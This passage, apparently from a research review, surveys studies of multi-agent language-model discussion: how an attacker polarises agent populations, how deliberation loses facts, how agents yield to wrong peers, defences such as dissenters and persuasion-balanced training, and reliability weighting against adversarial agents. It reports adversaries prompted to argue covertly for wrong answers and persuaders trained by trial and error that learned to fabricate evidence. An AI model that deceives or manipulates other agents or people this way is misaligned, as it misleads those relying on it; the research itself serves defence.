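|---|---|---|
| Variance of opinions | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| Division between camps (ER) | 0.130 | 0.213 |

Both measures rose in 44 of the 48 combinations of topic, model and memory system. The increases were about 49% and 64%, though an index of 0.213 is still well below the maximum of 0.5.

Most of the change came from agents that the attacker never contacted, as expected given that they make up 90% of the population. To test whether the arguments reached them through the targeted agents, Bu and colleagues hid everything those agents wrote from the rest. The camp index then stayed near its ordinary level on both topics tested, at 0.028 compared with the usual 0.024 on one and 0.053 compared with 0.052 on the other. The variance stayed close to normal on one topic but rose from 0.124 to 0.155 on the other.

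Targeting more agents did not reliably increase division. When Bu and colleagues raised the targeted share from 5% to 20%, the camp index rose from 0.059 to 0.081 and then fell to 0.056. They suggest that persuading more agents to join one camp can leave the other too small for a deep split. Letting each agent see more posts increased division more consistently. With 10% of agents targeted, the variance rose from 0.071 when agents saw one post at a time to 0.136 when they saw twelve.

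All eight topics were open-ended, so the result may not hold for questions with known answers, on which agents tend to converge. All agents in a run also used the same model and memory system, whereas populations on real platforms are mixed.

### Agreement with fewer facts

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, found that discussion instead moved agents towards uniform opinion, and examined what the agents lost in the process. They used 710 ethical dilemmas from Reddit on which human readers had disagreed, and 1,044 yes-or-no controversies from news articles. GPT-5 split each background story into short facts and marked as critical those whose omission could change how someone judged the issue. Human annotators agreed with these marks about 77% of the time.

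Each agent received some of the facts and an instruction to argue for yes or no. It then read other agents' posts and rewrote its own view over three rounds. The researchers measured the spread of positions by stance entropy,

H = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p),

where p is the share of agents that answer yes. Among eight agents, an even split gives 0.69, a split of seven to one gives 0.38, and unanimity gives 0. In GPT-4.1 groups, the entropy fell steadily from round to round.

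The facts disappeared at the same time. The table shows the percentage of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned after the third round.

| Model | Dilemmas, all agents connected | Dilemmas, chain | News, all agents connected | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 78.3% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.9% |

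In one case, a woman asks whether it would be wrong to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport before a holiday they have both paid for. The GPT-4.1 group kept 40% of the facts. One agent that had called her plan wrong went from six facts to three and switched to the opposite view.

Repeated rewriting explains only part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts on the news questions without reading anyone else's, they lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% in discussion. But the discussing agents had to fit both their own facts and a response to several other views into one paragraph, so some loss was almost inevitable. GPT-4.1 also tends to write briefly, averaging 87 words when asked to describe news articles, while the other two models averaged 133 and 146. The 72% figure often quoted from the study comes from GPT-4.1 and describes the worst cases.

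The missing facts can still matter. GPT-5 judged that the facts surviving anywhere in the group would give a misleading picture of the issue in 65% of the dilemmas and 58% of the news cases. In another test, on dilemmas where humans agreed and a single model with all the facts judged correctly, the groups reached the wrong verdict 19% of the time. Lost facts can't explain all of these errors, because the agents also started with incomplete information and assigned positions.

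In 59 to 76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer that the model gave when asked directly. The agents may also have converged because they drifted back to the model's usual opinion in later rounds, since only the first prompt included the instruction to argue for yes or no. The control without interaction measured facts and not positions, so it does not show how many agents would have changed sides without reading their peers.

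Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions much more varied but made little difference to how many facts they preserved. A mix of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents preserved 60% of the critical facts on the news questions, compared with 36% for a mix of three GPT versions. Wan and colleagues credit the variety of models, but Gemini and Qwen kept far more facts than GPT-4.1 in single-model groups, which could account for most of the difference.

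### Groups that start out agreeing

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports that discussion makes language-model agents slightly less alike. The study included 1,980 runs with five agents each, on 12 policy topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. It tested eleven configurations of models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The evidence on discussion comes from 1,320 of the runs, because in the other 660 the agents only answered a survey twice.

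Before and after two rounds of discussion, each agent rated a list of statements about the topic and ranked several policies. Dispersion is the average distance between two agents' full sets of answers.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human assemblies | 18.8 | 17.6 |
| Agents with a basic prompt | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Agents told to follow norms of good deliberation | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The agents began about a third as far apart as the humans and moved apart by 4 to 6%, while the humans moved together by about 6%. Flechtner compares the agents' figures with the human ones, not with the survey-only runs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of discussion from that of taking the survey twice. In the transcripts, the agents were polite and thorough but rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of a shared view.

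Agreement on a policy can hide disagreement about the reasons for it, and a good discussion may clarify the reasons without producing agreement. Flechtner therefore also uses the Deliberative Reason Index:

DRI = 1 − (2 / n) · Σ |c − p|.

For each of the n pairs of participants, c is the correlation between their ratings of the statements and p is the correlation between their policy rankings. The index is highest when every pair agrees on the policies to the same degree as on the statements. It rose by 0.029 in agent groups that followed deliberative norms, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies.

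### How far the two findings conflict

| | Wan and colleagues | Flechtner |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Moral dilemmas and news controversies | Policy questions from citizens' assemblies |
| Models | GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5-Flash | Eleven configurations, mostly of larger models |
| Starting positions | Assigned, yes or no | The models' own |
| Rounds of discussion | Three | Two |
| Measure | Split between yes and no | Distance between survey answers |
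| Change | Towards agreement | Slightly apart |

The different starting positions probably explain most of the conflict between the two findings. Wan and colleagues placed agents on opposite sides, so the group had a lot of room to converge. Flechtner's agents started close together, so almost any change in their answers, even a random one, would tend to move them apart. The findings are also consistent about where groups end up, since Flechtner's agents were still much more alike after the discussion than the humans were.

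The measures could give opposite results even within a single group. If five agents go from a three-to-two split to a unanimous yes, stance entropy falls to zero. But their ratings of 30 statements about costs, fairness and side effects might grow further apart, because each agent has picked up a different argument for the shared conclusion.

A small trial by Flechtner partly tests the first explanation. The agents received value profiles based on clusters of real participants' answers, which raised their starting distance from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. After discussion, their ratings of the statements agreed more, with the average correlation between agents up by 0.066, but agreement on policy rankings barely changed (−0.008). Agents that started far apart therefore converged on the reasons but not the conclusion, whereas the agents in Wan and colleagues' study converged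 on the conclusion. The trial covered only 60 discussions, three topics and two models, and the value profiles stayed in the agents' instructions throughout, which may have kept their policy choices from changing.

Differences in models, questions and randomness could also explain the conflicting results. Wan and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's word choices unusually varied, while Flechtner used one that makes them nearly deterministic. Neither study applied the other's measure to its own transcripts. An experiment that applied both measures to the same agents, starting once from assigned positions and once from their own, could show how much of the conflict remains.

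## Prompts, dissent and training that resist wrong peers

Wan and colleagues kept their agents' opinions varied by telling the agents to be stubborn. On questions with a right answer, stubbornness can also stop an agent from abandoning a correct answer when its peers are mistaken. But a stubborn agent also ignores peers that are right, which defeats the purpose of sharing reasoning so that agents can correct one another.

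Judging a defence requires two measures. Resistance is the rate at which an agent keeps a correct answer when its peers assert a wrong one. Receptivity is the rate at which an agent with a wrong answer accepts a correct one from its peers. An agent that never changes its answer has perfect resistance and zero receptivity, so a test that measured only resistance would give it a perfect score even though it gains nothing from the discussion.

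### How often a wrong group prevails

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured both rates in 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after reading short scripted messages from other AI assistants. If the model had been right, most or all of these peers gave a wrong answer, and if it had been wrong, they gave the right one. The questions came from MMLU (general exams), GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (facts, without answer options). The table shows how often the models replaced a correct answer with the peers' wrong one.

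| Peers' messages | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, each "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, each with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Claims of certainty made the peers less persuasive on all three question sets, for at least 21 of the 23 models on each. The one-line reason made them slightly more persuasive on average, but only for 12 to 16 of the models. That reason was just that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a real argument.

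The study has no self-reflection control, so some answers might have changed without peer influence. However, 84 to 89% of the abandoned answers changed to the wrong answer that the peers had given, which random changes would not produce. Lucky guesses also inflate the reversal rates, because models abandon guesses easily. Among answers that models had kept after seeing one wrong peer, four wrong peers reversed 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

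Models gave way less often on subjects they knew better. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between the models' accuracy and their rate of giving way was −0.92. A model's size did not predict how often it gave way. On MMLU, the steadiest model, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, gave up only 1.8% of its correct answers, while the least steady, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, gave up 83.7%. Yi's steadiness did not carry over to SimpleQA, where it gave up 63% of its correct answers.

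Live debates can be at least as damaging as these scripts. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Ministral, a small model, abandoned 70% of its correct answers on a set of hard arithmetic problems after reading its peers' reasoning.

### What an instruction to stand firm costs

Hussain and Nielbo tested six defences, four from earlier work and two of their own. Each cell shows the percentage-point change in resistance, then in receptivity, compared with no defence.

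| Defence | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate: one of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| Question Distillation: focus only on the question and the facts | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona: act as a confident, independent expert | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reflection: reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
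| Anchored Reconsideration: change only for a specific reason | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning first: work through the question before answering | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

Reflection gave the largest gain in resistance on MMLU, from 74.9% to 82.8%, but receptivity fell from 59.6% to 44.3%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is usually right when an agent disagrees with its peers. Suppose the agent is right in a share a of such disagreements and the peers in a share b. The agent's accuracy afterwards is

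a × resistance + b × receptivity.

If each side is right half of the time, Reflection lowers accuracy from 67% to 64%. If the agent is right 80% of the time and its peers 20%, Reflection raises accuracy from 72% to 75%. It breaks even when the agent is right about 1.9 times as often as the group (15.3 / 7.9). That condition is hard to meet for an agent that disagrees with four equally able peers, unless the four have copied one another or share a misconception. Question Distillation breaks even at a ratio of only 1.1, so it can help even when the agent is right only slightly more often than the group.

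When Hussain and Nielbo plotted receptivity against resistance, the results for no defence and for the five defences that asked for an immediate answer fell close to a single downward-sloping line. They call this line a frontier because each instruction moved the models along it and none moved them above it. The same trade-off appeared within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two sets, so it isn't just a product of averaging. Hao and colleagues' warning, which resembles Anchored Reconsideration, also suppressed good and bad changes alike.

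In Kawada and Kellis's formula, a message adds a push t to the reader's own weighted leaning. An instruction to distrust peers probably reduces t whether the peers are right or wrong, so it would not make the model more selective. For that, the model would have to give more weight to its own knowledge or acquire better knowledge. This is only an interpretation, because nobody has fitted the formula to these defences.

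The frontier also depends on how the models had to respond. Under Reflection, they were told to reconsider carefully but had to reply at once with a single letter or a short phrase, and most had no room to reason, whereas some of the original methods used several turns. The result is strong evidence against such short instructions, but weaker evidence about defences that give an agent time to deliberate.

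### Reasoning before answering

When the models reasoned first, they had up to 2,048 tokens to work through the question. The average effect on MMLU was too small to distinguish from chance, but the effect differed between subjects. Hussain and Nielbo separated 20 subjects whose answers a model can usually derive, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, from 37 that depend mostly on recall, such as history and law.

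| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable subjects: resistance | 70.7% | 77.9% |
| Derivable subjects: receptivity | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Recall subjects: resistance | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| Recall subjects: receptivity | 57.9% | 56.7% |

On the derivable subjects, reasoning raised both rates. Deriving an answer gives the agent evidence that doesn't come from its peers. This can help it keep a correct answer when the group is wrong, or fix its own mistake when the group is right. In the van example, Agent B could work out the two travel times and reject 45, while Agent A could do the same and accept 40.

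Reasoning works as a defence only if the model can derive the answer correctly. GPQA answers can often be derived, but the models got only 37% of them right on their own. On those questions, reasoning made the models more resistant to wrong peers but less receptive to correct ones, as the other defences did. SimpleQA questions offer almost nothing to derive. An outside check, such as running a program, might help where the model's own reasoning fails, though Hussain and Nielbo did not test one.

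The researchers divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, so the result is less secure. A rater who knew nothing about the study agreed with 56 of the 57 assignments, and the difference appeared in both halves of the subject list, but a new set of questions would be a better test. The study also has no condition in which the models reason alone, so some of the rise in receptivity may come from answers that reasoning would have corrected without any peers. Those corrections would still make the group more accurate, but they would not show that the models had become more receptive to their peers.

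Hussain and Nielbo recommend having agents derive an answer before they see their peers' answers. They did not test this, because the peers' messages in their experiment were already in the prompt when the models started to reason. Deriving the answer first might work better, since the peers could not then influence the derivation.

### Yielding in models without preference training

A common explanation for yielding is preference training, which teaches a model to give responses that people rate highly. People often like agreement, so this could teach a model to agree. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested this explanation in *Not Just RLHF* by comparing instruction-tuned models with their base versions, which had learned only to predict text.

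Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 400 humanities questions for which it gave the correct answer a probability above 80%. Three other small models argued for the same wrong answer, and the prompt then added that all three agreed. The researchers counted the model as yielding if its internal state just before it answered was closer to states typical of the wrong answer than to those typical of the right one. The model yielded on 76% of the questions. It yielded on 98% when the same arguments appeared as its own earlier messages or as output from a tool.

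Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models yielded too. They compared four model families under three kinds of pressure, and the base version yielded at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The base version of Qwen-2.5-7B yielded on 92% of questions when the arguments were presented as its own earlier messages, compared with 38% for the tuned version. Both exceptions involved Mistral, whose base version still yielded on 58% and 96% of questions.

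Preference training therefore can't be the only cause, and some tuning appears to reduce the problem. But the tuned models had also learned from example conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. Preference training may still increase yielding in some models while other parts of tuning reduce it.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also used activation patching to find where in the model the peers' influence enters. They ran the model once with the question alone and once with the peers' arguments added. They copied the internal state from the first run into the second at a chosen layer and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability returned. If the copied state restores the answer, most of the peers' influence has entered by that layer; otherwise, later layers are still drawing it from the messages.

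Copying the state at layers 10 to 12 of Llama's 32 layers had no effect. Copying it at layer 14 began to restore the correct answer's probability, and copying it at layer 18 or later restored 97% of the loss. The recovery occurred over the same range of layers in Mistral-7B. Within that range, almost all of the effect passed through attention, as in Batra and colleagues' blocking experiments.

Knowing where peer pressure acts inside a model doesn't yet provide a good way to correct its effects. When the researchers reset the 100 internal features that peer pressure had changed most, the probability of the peers' wrong answer fell by 22 percentage points, but that of the correct answer rose by less than 4. Most of the rest went to the other wrong options.

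### Correct and incorrect dissenters

Replacing one of the three wrong peers with a peer that argued for the correct answer was far more effective:

| How the software presented the peers | Three wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 75.8% | 5.3% |
| As the model's own earlier messages | 97.8% | 24.5% |
| As output from a tool | 97.8% | 44.3% |

A single correct dissenter cut yielding by 54 to 73 percentage points. Even a dissenter that stated the right answer without an argument produced about 80 to 90% of that reduction. When the peers appeared in the user's message, one dissenter also held yielding to 20% or less against three, four or five wrong peers.

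This seems to conflict with Hussain and Nielbo's study, in which Devil's Advocate barely changed resistance and lowered it in 14 of the 23 models on MMLU. But the devil's advocate in that study gave another wrong answer. When the dissenting peer gave the right answer instead, the rate at which models adopted the majority's answer fell by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. Both kinds of dissenter broke the group's unanimity and left three peers behind the same wrong answer, so the benefit came mainly from what the dissenter said.

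A correct dissenter supports an answer that the model already favours. That may explain why the effect was so much larger for Kumarappan and Mujoo, who used only questions that the model answered confidently and correctly. Hussain and Nielbo's questions included many that the model had answered correctly by luck, so a dissenter had less existing knowledge to support.

The size of the larger effect also depends on the set-up. Adding the line telling the model that all its peers agreed raised yielding to three unnamed arguments from 36% to 81%. That line would be false with a dissenter present, so some of the dissenter's benefit may come from the line's absence. The prompts also ended with "The correct answer is (", which forced an immediate choice. Without that ending, a correct dissenter among four peers reduced yielding by 32 points, from 68% to 36%, compared with 67.5 points when the model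 had to choose at once.

Kumarappan and Mujoo recommend building dissent into multi-agent systems, but their dissenters had the correct answer. Without that answer, a system can only tell an agent to disagree. The agent then has to argue for a wrong answer whenever the majority is right, and it may not find the right one when the majority is wrong. It might be safer to show agents any minority answers their peers reached separately, since those are at least actual attempts to answer the question.

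Warnings in the prompt protected models less consistently than a correct dissenter did. The best of the five warnings that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested told the model to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said and to verify them with its own reasoning. It cut yielding from 76% to 11%, but only from 64% to 50% when the model saw the wrong answer stated without any mention of other models. They did not test whether the warning also made the model reject correct peers.

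### Training on both kinds of persuasion

A developer can also train a model to tell good corrections from bad ones. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes a method called persuasion-balanced training. The researchers built the training data from conversations between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B about trivia questions. Each model first answered separately, and then the two took turns replying to each other. At each turn, the researchers generated several alternative replies from the same point in the conversation. A model trying to persuade argued from logic, emotion or credibility, while a model being persuaded followed an instruction either to accept or to resist.

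The result is a tree of possible conversations. Each reply y receives a score that counts the correct answers in it and in everything that follows:

s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′),

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the direct replies y′ to it. Suppose Agent B has just read the argument for 45. In one branch it keeps 40, and two of Agent A's three possible responses then concede the point, for a score of 1 + 2 = 3. In the other branch Agent B accepts 45, the agents agree, and the conversation ends with a score of 0. The two replies become a training pair in which keeping 40 is the preferred one. Other pairs start with a mistaken agent and prefer the reply that accepts a correction. Pairs that reward resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some of them to balance the two kinds.

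They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies and then applied direct preference optimisation, which minimises the average of

−log σ( β log [p(y₊) / p₀(y₊)] − β log [p(y₋) / p₀(y₋)] ).

Here y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ is the rejected one. The model in training gives a reply probability p after the same conversation, and a fixed reference copy gives it probability p₀. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training separates the two replies. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the reference copy to write the preferred reply and less likely to write the rejected one.

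For comparison, the researchers also trained some versions only to resist challenges and others only to accept them. They tested every version on new trivia conversations, half with a wrong challenge to a correct answer and half with a correct challenge to a wrong one. Each cell gives accuracy on the wrong challenges (resistance), then on the correct ones (receptivity).

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
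|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% / 66% | 27% / 59% | 55% / 62% |
| Accept only | 21% / 63% | 28% / 57% | 42% / 66% |
| Resist only | 65% / 22% | 55% / 19% | 51% / 14% |
| Balanced | 53% / 59% | 62% / 60% | 80% / 69% |

Balanced training more than doubled the smaller Llama model's resistance without reducing its receptivity, and improved both rates in the larger one. Mistral gained 28 points of resistance and lost 6 of receptivity, a much better trade-off than the prompts produced. Training can therefore increase resistance without reducing receptivity, at least on questions like those it used.

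The analysis of the trained Llama-3.1-8B model suggests how the training helps. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its current answer and to the alternative. How confident each message sounded made no significant difference. In Kawada and Kellis's terms, the training may have raised w, the weight that a model gives to its own knowledge. If so, it would help less with mistakes that the model itself rates as plausible, which copies of the model tend to share.

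Measuring only how much accuracy changes after a challenge can mislead, as the resist-only versions show. When a challenger asked "Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%. The resist-only version's accuracy barely changed, but it was only about 44%, because in some training runs the model had learned to refuse to answer. The balanced version scored 73% both before and after the challenge.

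Using the balanced 70B model also made the accuracy of a team with an untrained 8B model depend less on which model went first. On commonsense questions, which were not part of the training, the untrained pair scored 78.5% after discussion when the weaker model went first and 73.2% when the stronger one did. With the balanced model, the scores were 77.7% and 78.5%. Both models answer separately before the discussion, so the one that goes first is also the first to revise after reading its partner's answer. These teams had only two members, so the results don't show how a balanced model would respond to a unanimous group.

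### Later training methods

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, applied the same idea to Llama-3.1-8B, using harder exam questions from MMLU-Pro and a set of safety questions. A persuader challenged the model's answer three times, correctly if the model had been wrong and misleadingly if it had been right.

| Defence | Exams: resistance | Exams: receptivity | Safety: resistance | Safety: receptivity |
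|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 99% | 6% | 72% |
| Cautious prompt | 5% | 99% | 19% | 87% |
| Training to resist only | 93% | 14% | 99% | 1% |
| Training on both | 26% | 89% | 86% | 70% |

Balanced training worked very well on the safety questions, but the model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its correct exam answers. This may be because unsafe answers share recognisable features, while wrong exam answers do not. Training also raised the model's accuracy on the safety questions before any persuasion, from 72% to 89%, so it had apparently learned more about which answers are safe. The cautious prompt raised both rates on the safety questions. None of Hussain and Nielbo's short instructions raised both on any of their three sets.

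Training isn't always better than a prompt. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 400 examples helped Qwen-2.5-72B resist persuasion much more than it did a smaller Qwen model. For Llama 3.3-70B, a prompt worked better than fine-tuning.

*Learning from Self-Debate*, whose theory of private critique appeared earlier, also provides a training method. A model writes several solutions to a maths problem. The software then shows it two solutions with different answers, usually the two most common answers, and asks for a new solution. The model earns a reward for a correct final answer in either round. In the second round, it can use one of the two solutions or find a third. *Learning from Self-Debate* compares this method with ordinary training that rewards only the first round. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of maths problems, for five copies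 of each model before and after one round of debate.

| Model | Ordinary training | Self-debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |

Debate added 1.7 to 4.9 points to a vote after self-debate training, but almost nothing after ordinary training. These averages don't show how much of the gain came from resistance and how much from receptivity. Mathematics is also the kind of subject on which reasoning first helped with both. The method needs training questions whose answers software can check.

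Persuaders may also lie more when they are trained against resistant listeners. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes small Qwen models that learned by trial and error to shift a listener's beliefs, with no penalty for lying. After 100 training steps, persuaders trained on a neutral listener used false information 73% of the time, and those trained on a stubborn one did so almost always. In one set of tests against stubborn listeners, invented claims per conversation rose from about one to more than six. An agent that is merely harder to persuade may therefore face more fabricated evidence from an adversary trained against it.

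## Estimating which agents are reliable

A group of agents can give more weight to members that have been right before, whereas an instruction to distrust peers applies equally to all of them. Models respond to a stated track record, but someone has to compile it, and the model determines how much it counts. A statistical method can compile the record and set the weights outside the model, so the wording of a message doesn't affect either.

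### Weighting votes by past accuracy

Suppose agents vote on a question with two possible answers, and let μ be an agent's reliability, the probability that its vote is right. If both answers start out equally likely and agents err independently, each vote multiplies the odds on its answer by μ / (1 − μ). The vote's proper weight is the logarithm of that factor:

w = log(μ / (1 − μ)).

Nitzan and Paroush proved in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that no other fixed rule for combining such votes is right more often.

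An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One 90% agent can outvote five 60% agents, but not six. An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its vote for an answer counts against that answer. Majority voting is the special case in which all agents have the same positive weight.

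The rule assumes that the ratings are accurate, and it gives too much weight to mistakes that agents share or copy.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reliability without knowing the right answers. Their model gives each observer a table of error rates that records how often it reports each answer when a given answer is true. A simpler version gives each observer a single error rate. The procedure starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each observer agrees with it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to observers that agreed more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

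The procedure fails when a majority is consistently wrong. Suppose two of three agents usually agree on yes-or-no questions and the third usually contradicts them. The votes are equally consistent with the pair being honest and the third agent lying, or the reverse. A procedure that starts from the majority vote will rate the pair as reliable in both cases.

In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) ran the single-rate version on groups in which two of the three agents were adversaries, and it was right 17.5% of the time. Reversing all its conclusions would have given 82.5%, but the votes contain no evidence for preferring the reversed conclusions. The procedure also did worse than a majority vote in honest groups (65.9% compared with 73.4%), because it rated one agent as almost infallible and followed that agent on every question.

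### From debate moves to a probability

Stan and Napoletano settle which side to believe with a few questions whose answers are known. Their method, Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation (BDA), applies the Dawid and Skene model to the moves agents make in a debate. The protocol allows three kinds of move, and the software turns each into support for an answer or opposition to one:

| Move | How the software reads it |
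|---|---|
| Propose an answer | Support for that answer |
| Concede to another agent | Support for the other agent's answer |
| Challenge another agent | Opposition to the other agent's answer |

The software ignores the text of the agents' arguments and any confidence they state, so neither can affect the calculation directly. Both can still change what other agents propose.

The software next rates the agents on about 25 labelled questions. Let r_i be the share of agent i's moves that supported the correct answer or opposed a wrong one, and let r̄ be the group's average. The agent's rating is

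μ_i = b + κ(r_i − r̄),

kept between 0.05 and 0.95. Here b is the rating of an average agent, and κ sets how much a better or worse record changes it. Another setting, s, controls how firmly the software holds the rating, which it stores as two numbers, α_i = μ_i · s and β_i = (1 − μ_i) · s. The software chooses b, κ and s by testing different values on the labelled questions.

For a new question with K possible answers, the probability that answer g is correct is then proportional to

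P₀(g) · Π_i B(α_i + c_i, β_i + d_i) · (K − 1)^−(N_i − e_i).

P₀(g) is the probability of g before the debate. Agent i has made N_i moves, of which c_i fit the hypothesis that g is correct, d_i conflict with it, and e_i directly support g. B is the beta function, which here averages over the agent's possible reliabilities. The last factor spreads an agent's mistakes over the wrong answers and equals 1 when there are only two answers.

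If each agent makes one move on a two-answer question, the formula reduces to the rule of Nitzan and Paroush. Suppose an agent rated 0.65 picks option A, and two agents rated 0.20 pick option B. The vote for A multiplies the odds on A by 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86. Each vote for B multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, because those agents are usually wrong. The odds on A become 1.86 × 4 × 4 = 29.7 to 1, a probability of 0.97, although a majority vote would pick B.

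Repeated moves by one agent count for less than separate votes would. In one debate from the experiments, two adversaries rated 0.37 and 0.44 opposed a true claim. An honest agent rated 0.75 supported it, switched sides under pressure and switched back. The more active adversary made three moves against the claim, which together raised its log-odds by 1.18, whereas three separate votes with the same rating would have raised them by 1.65. The claim ended with a probability of 0.89, and two-thirds of its final log-odds came from the adversaries' moves.

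### Accuracy and calibration in honest groups

Probabilities are well calibrated if answers given a probability of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Stan and Napoletano measured calibration by sorting answers into groups by stated probability, comparing each group's average probability with its accuracy, and averaging the gaps. Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, all small or older models, debated each of the 1,500 true-or-false claims three times.

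| Method | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 16.0 points |
| Best single agent | 74.4% | 6.7 points |
| Logistic regression on the same moves | 75.1% | 12.0 points |
| BDA, one rating per agent | 75.1% | 1.6 points |
| BDA, table of error rates per agent | 75.8% | 1.7 points |
| ArgLLMs | 78.8% | 16.5 points |

The share of agents that give an answer is a poor estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. When agents were unanimous, the vote share implied certainty, but they were wrong 18% of the time. BDA's probabilities were far closer to the truth, but a standard correction using the same number of labelled questions reduced the gap between the majority vote's probabilities and the truth to 0.6 points. BDA's remaining advantage over the vote was 1.7 points of accuracy, and its lead over the best single agent was too small to distinguish from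 chance.

ArgLLMs was the most accurate method on these claims. It has a separate model write and score arguments for and against each claim, without input from the group. This costs about $0.0015 per question, while BDA needs no further model calls after the debate.

On questions with more than two options, the majority vote was slightly more accurate than BDA. It scored 61.9% to BDA's 61.4% on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe, and 77.0% to 76.4% on four-option exam questions from MMLU. BDA was also badly overconfident, with calibration gaps of 30 and 18 points, because it treated several related moves by one agent as independent evidence. Reducing the weight of every move by the same factor cut the gaps to about 5 and 4 points.

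### Results with persistent adversaries

For the attacks, Stan and Napoletano replaced one or two of the three agents with adversaries. They prompted the adversaries with the correct answer and told them to argue for the most defensible wrong answer, support one another and otherwise behave like ordinary members. The adversaries kept the same places in the group on every question, including the labelled ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

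| Method | Claims, 1 adversary | Claims, 2 | PubMedQA, 1 | PubMedQA, 2 | MMLU, 1 | MMLU, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.3 | 36.9 | 44.2 | 20.9 | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| Single-rate estimate without labels | 66.4 | 17.8 | 56.4 | 28.2 | 77.4 | 0.1 |
| Logistic regression | 81.4 | 86.5 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 81.3 | 74.3 |
| BDA, one rating per agent | 79.4 | 73.4 | 60.8 | 47.1 | 73.3 | 69.8 |
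| BDA, table of error rates | 81.2 | 89.2 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 75.2 | 72.1 |

Weighting by reliability therefore protects a group even when most of its members are adversaries, as long as the labelled questions have revealed which members they are. Logistic regression did about as well as the Bayesian formula with one adversary, and better on MMLU, so the formula is not essential. The table of error rates works best when an answer means the same thing on every question, as "yes" and "maybe" do in PubMedQA. In MMLU, option B means something different each time, so there is no pattern to learn. Shuffling the answer labels from question to question lowered this version of BDA's score by 10 points on PubMedQA and by almost nothing on MMLU.

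The 89.2% with two adversaries is higher than the 75.8% in honest groups partly because the adversaries knew the correct answer, so on a true-or-false claim their opposition revealed it to anyone who knew they were lying. A real attacker may not know the answer, and one who understood the weighting could tell the truth some of the time, which would make it harder to identify. In a simulation, Stan and Napoletano changed a set share of two agents' moves to wrong ones. BDA with one rating per agent was right 92% of the time when they changed every move, but only 68% when they changed 40%.

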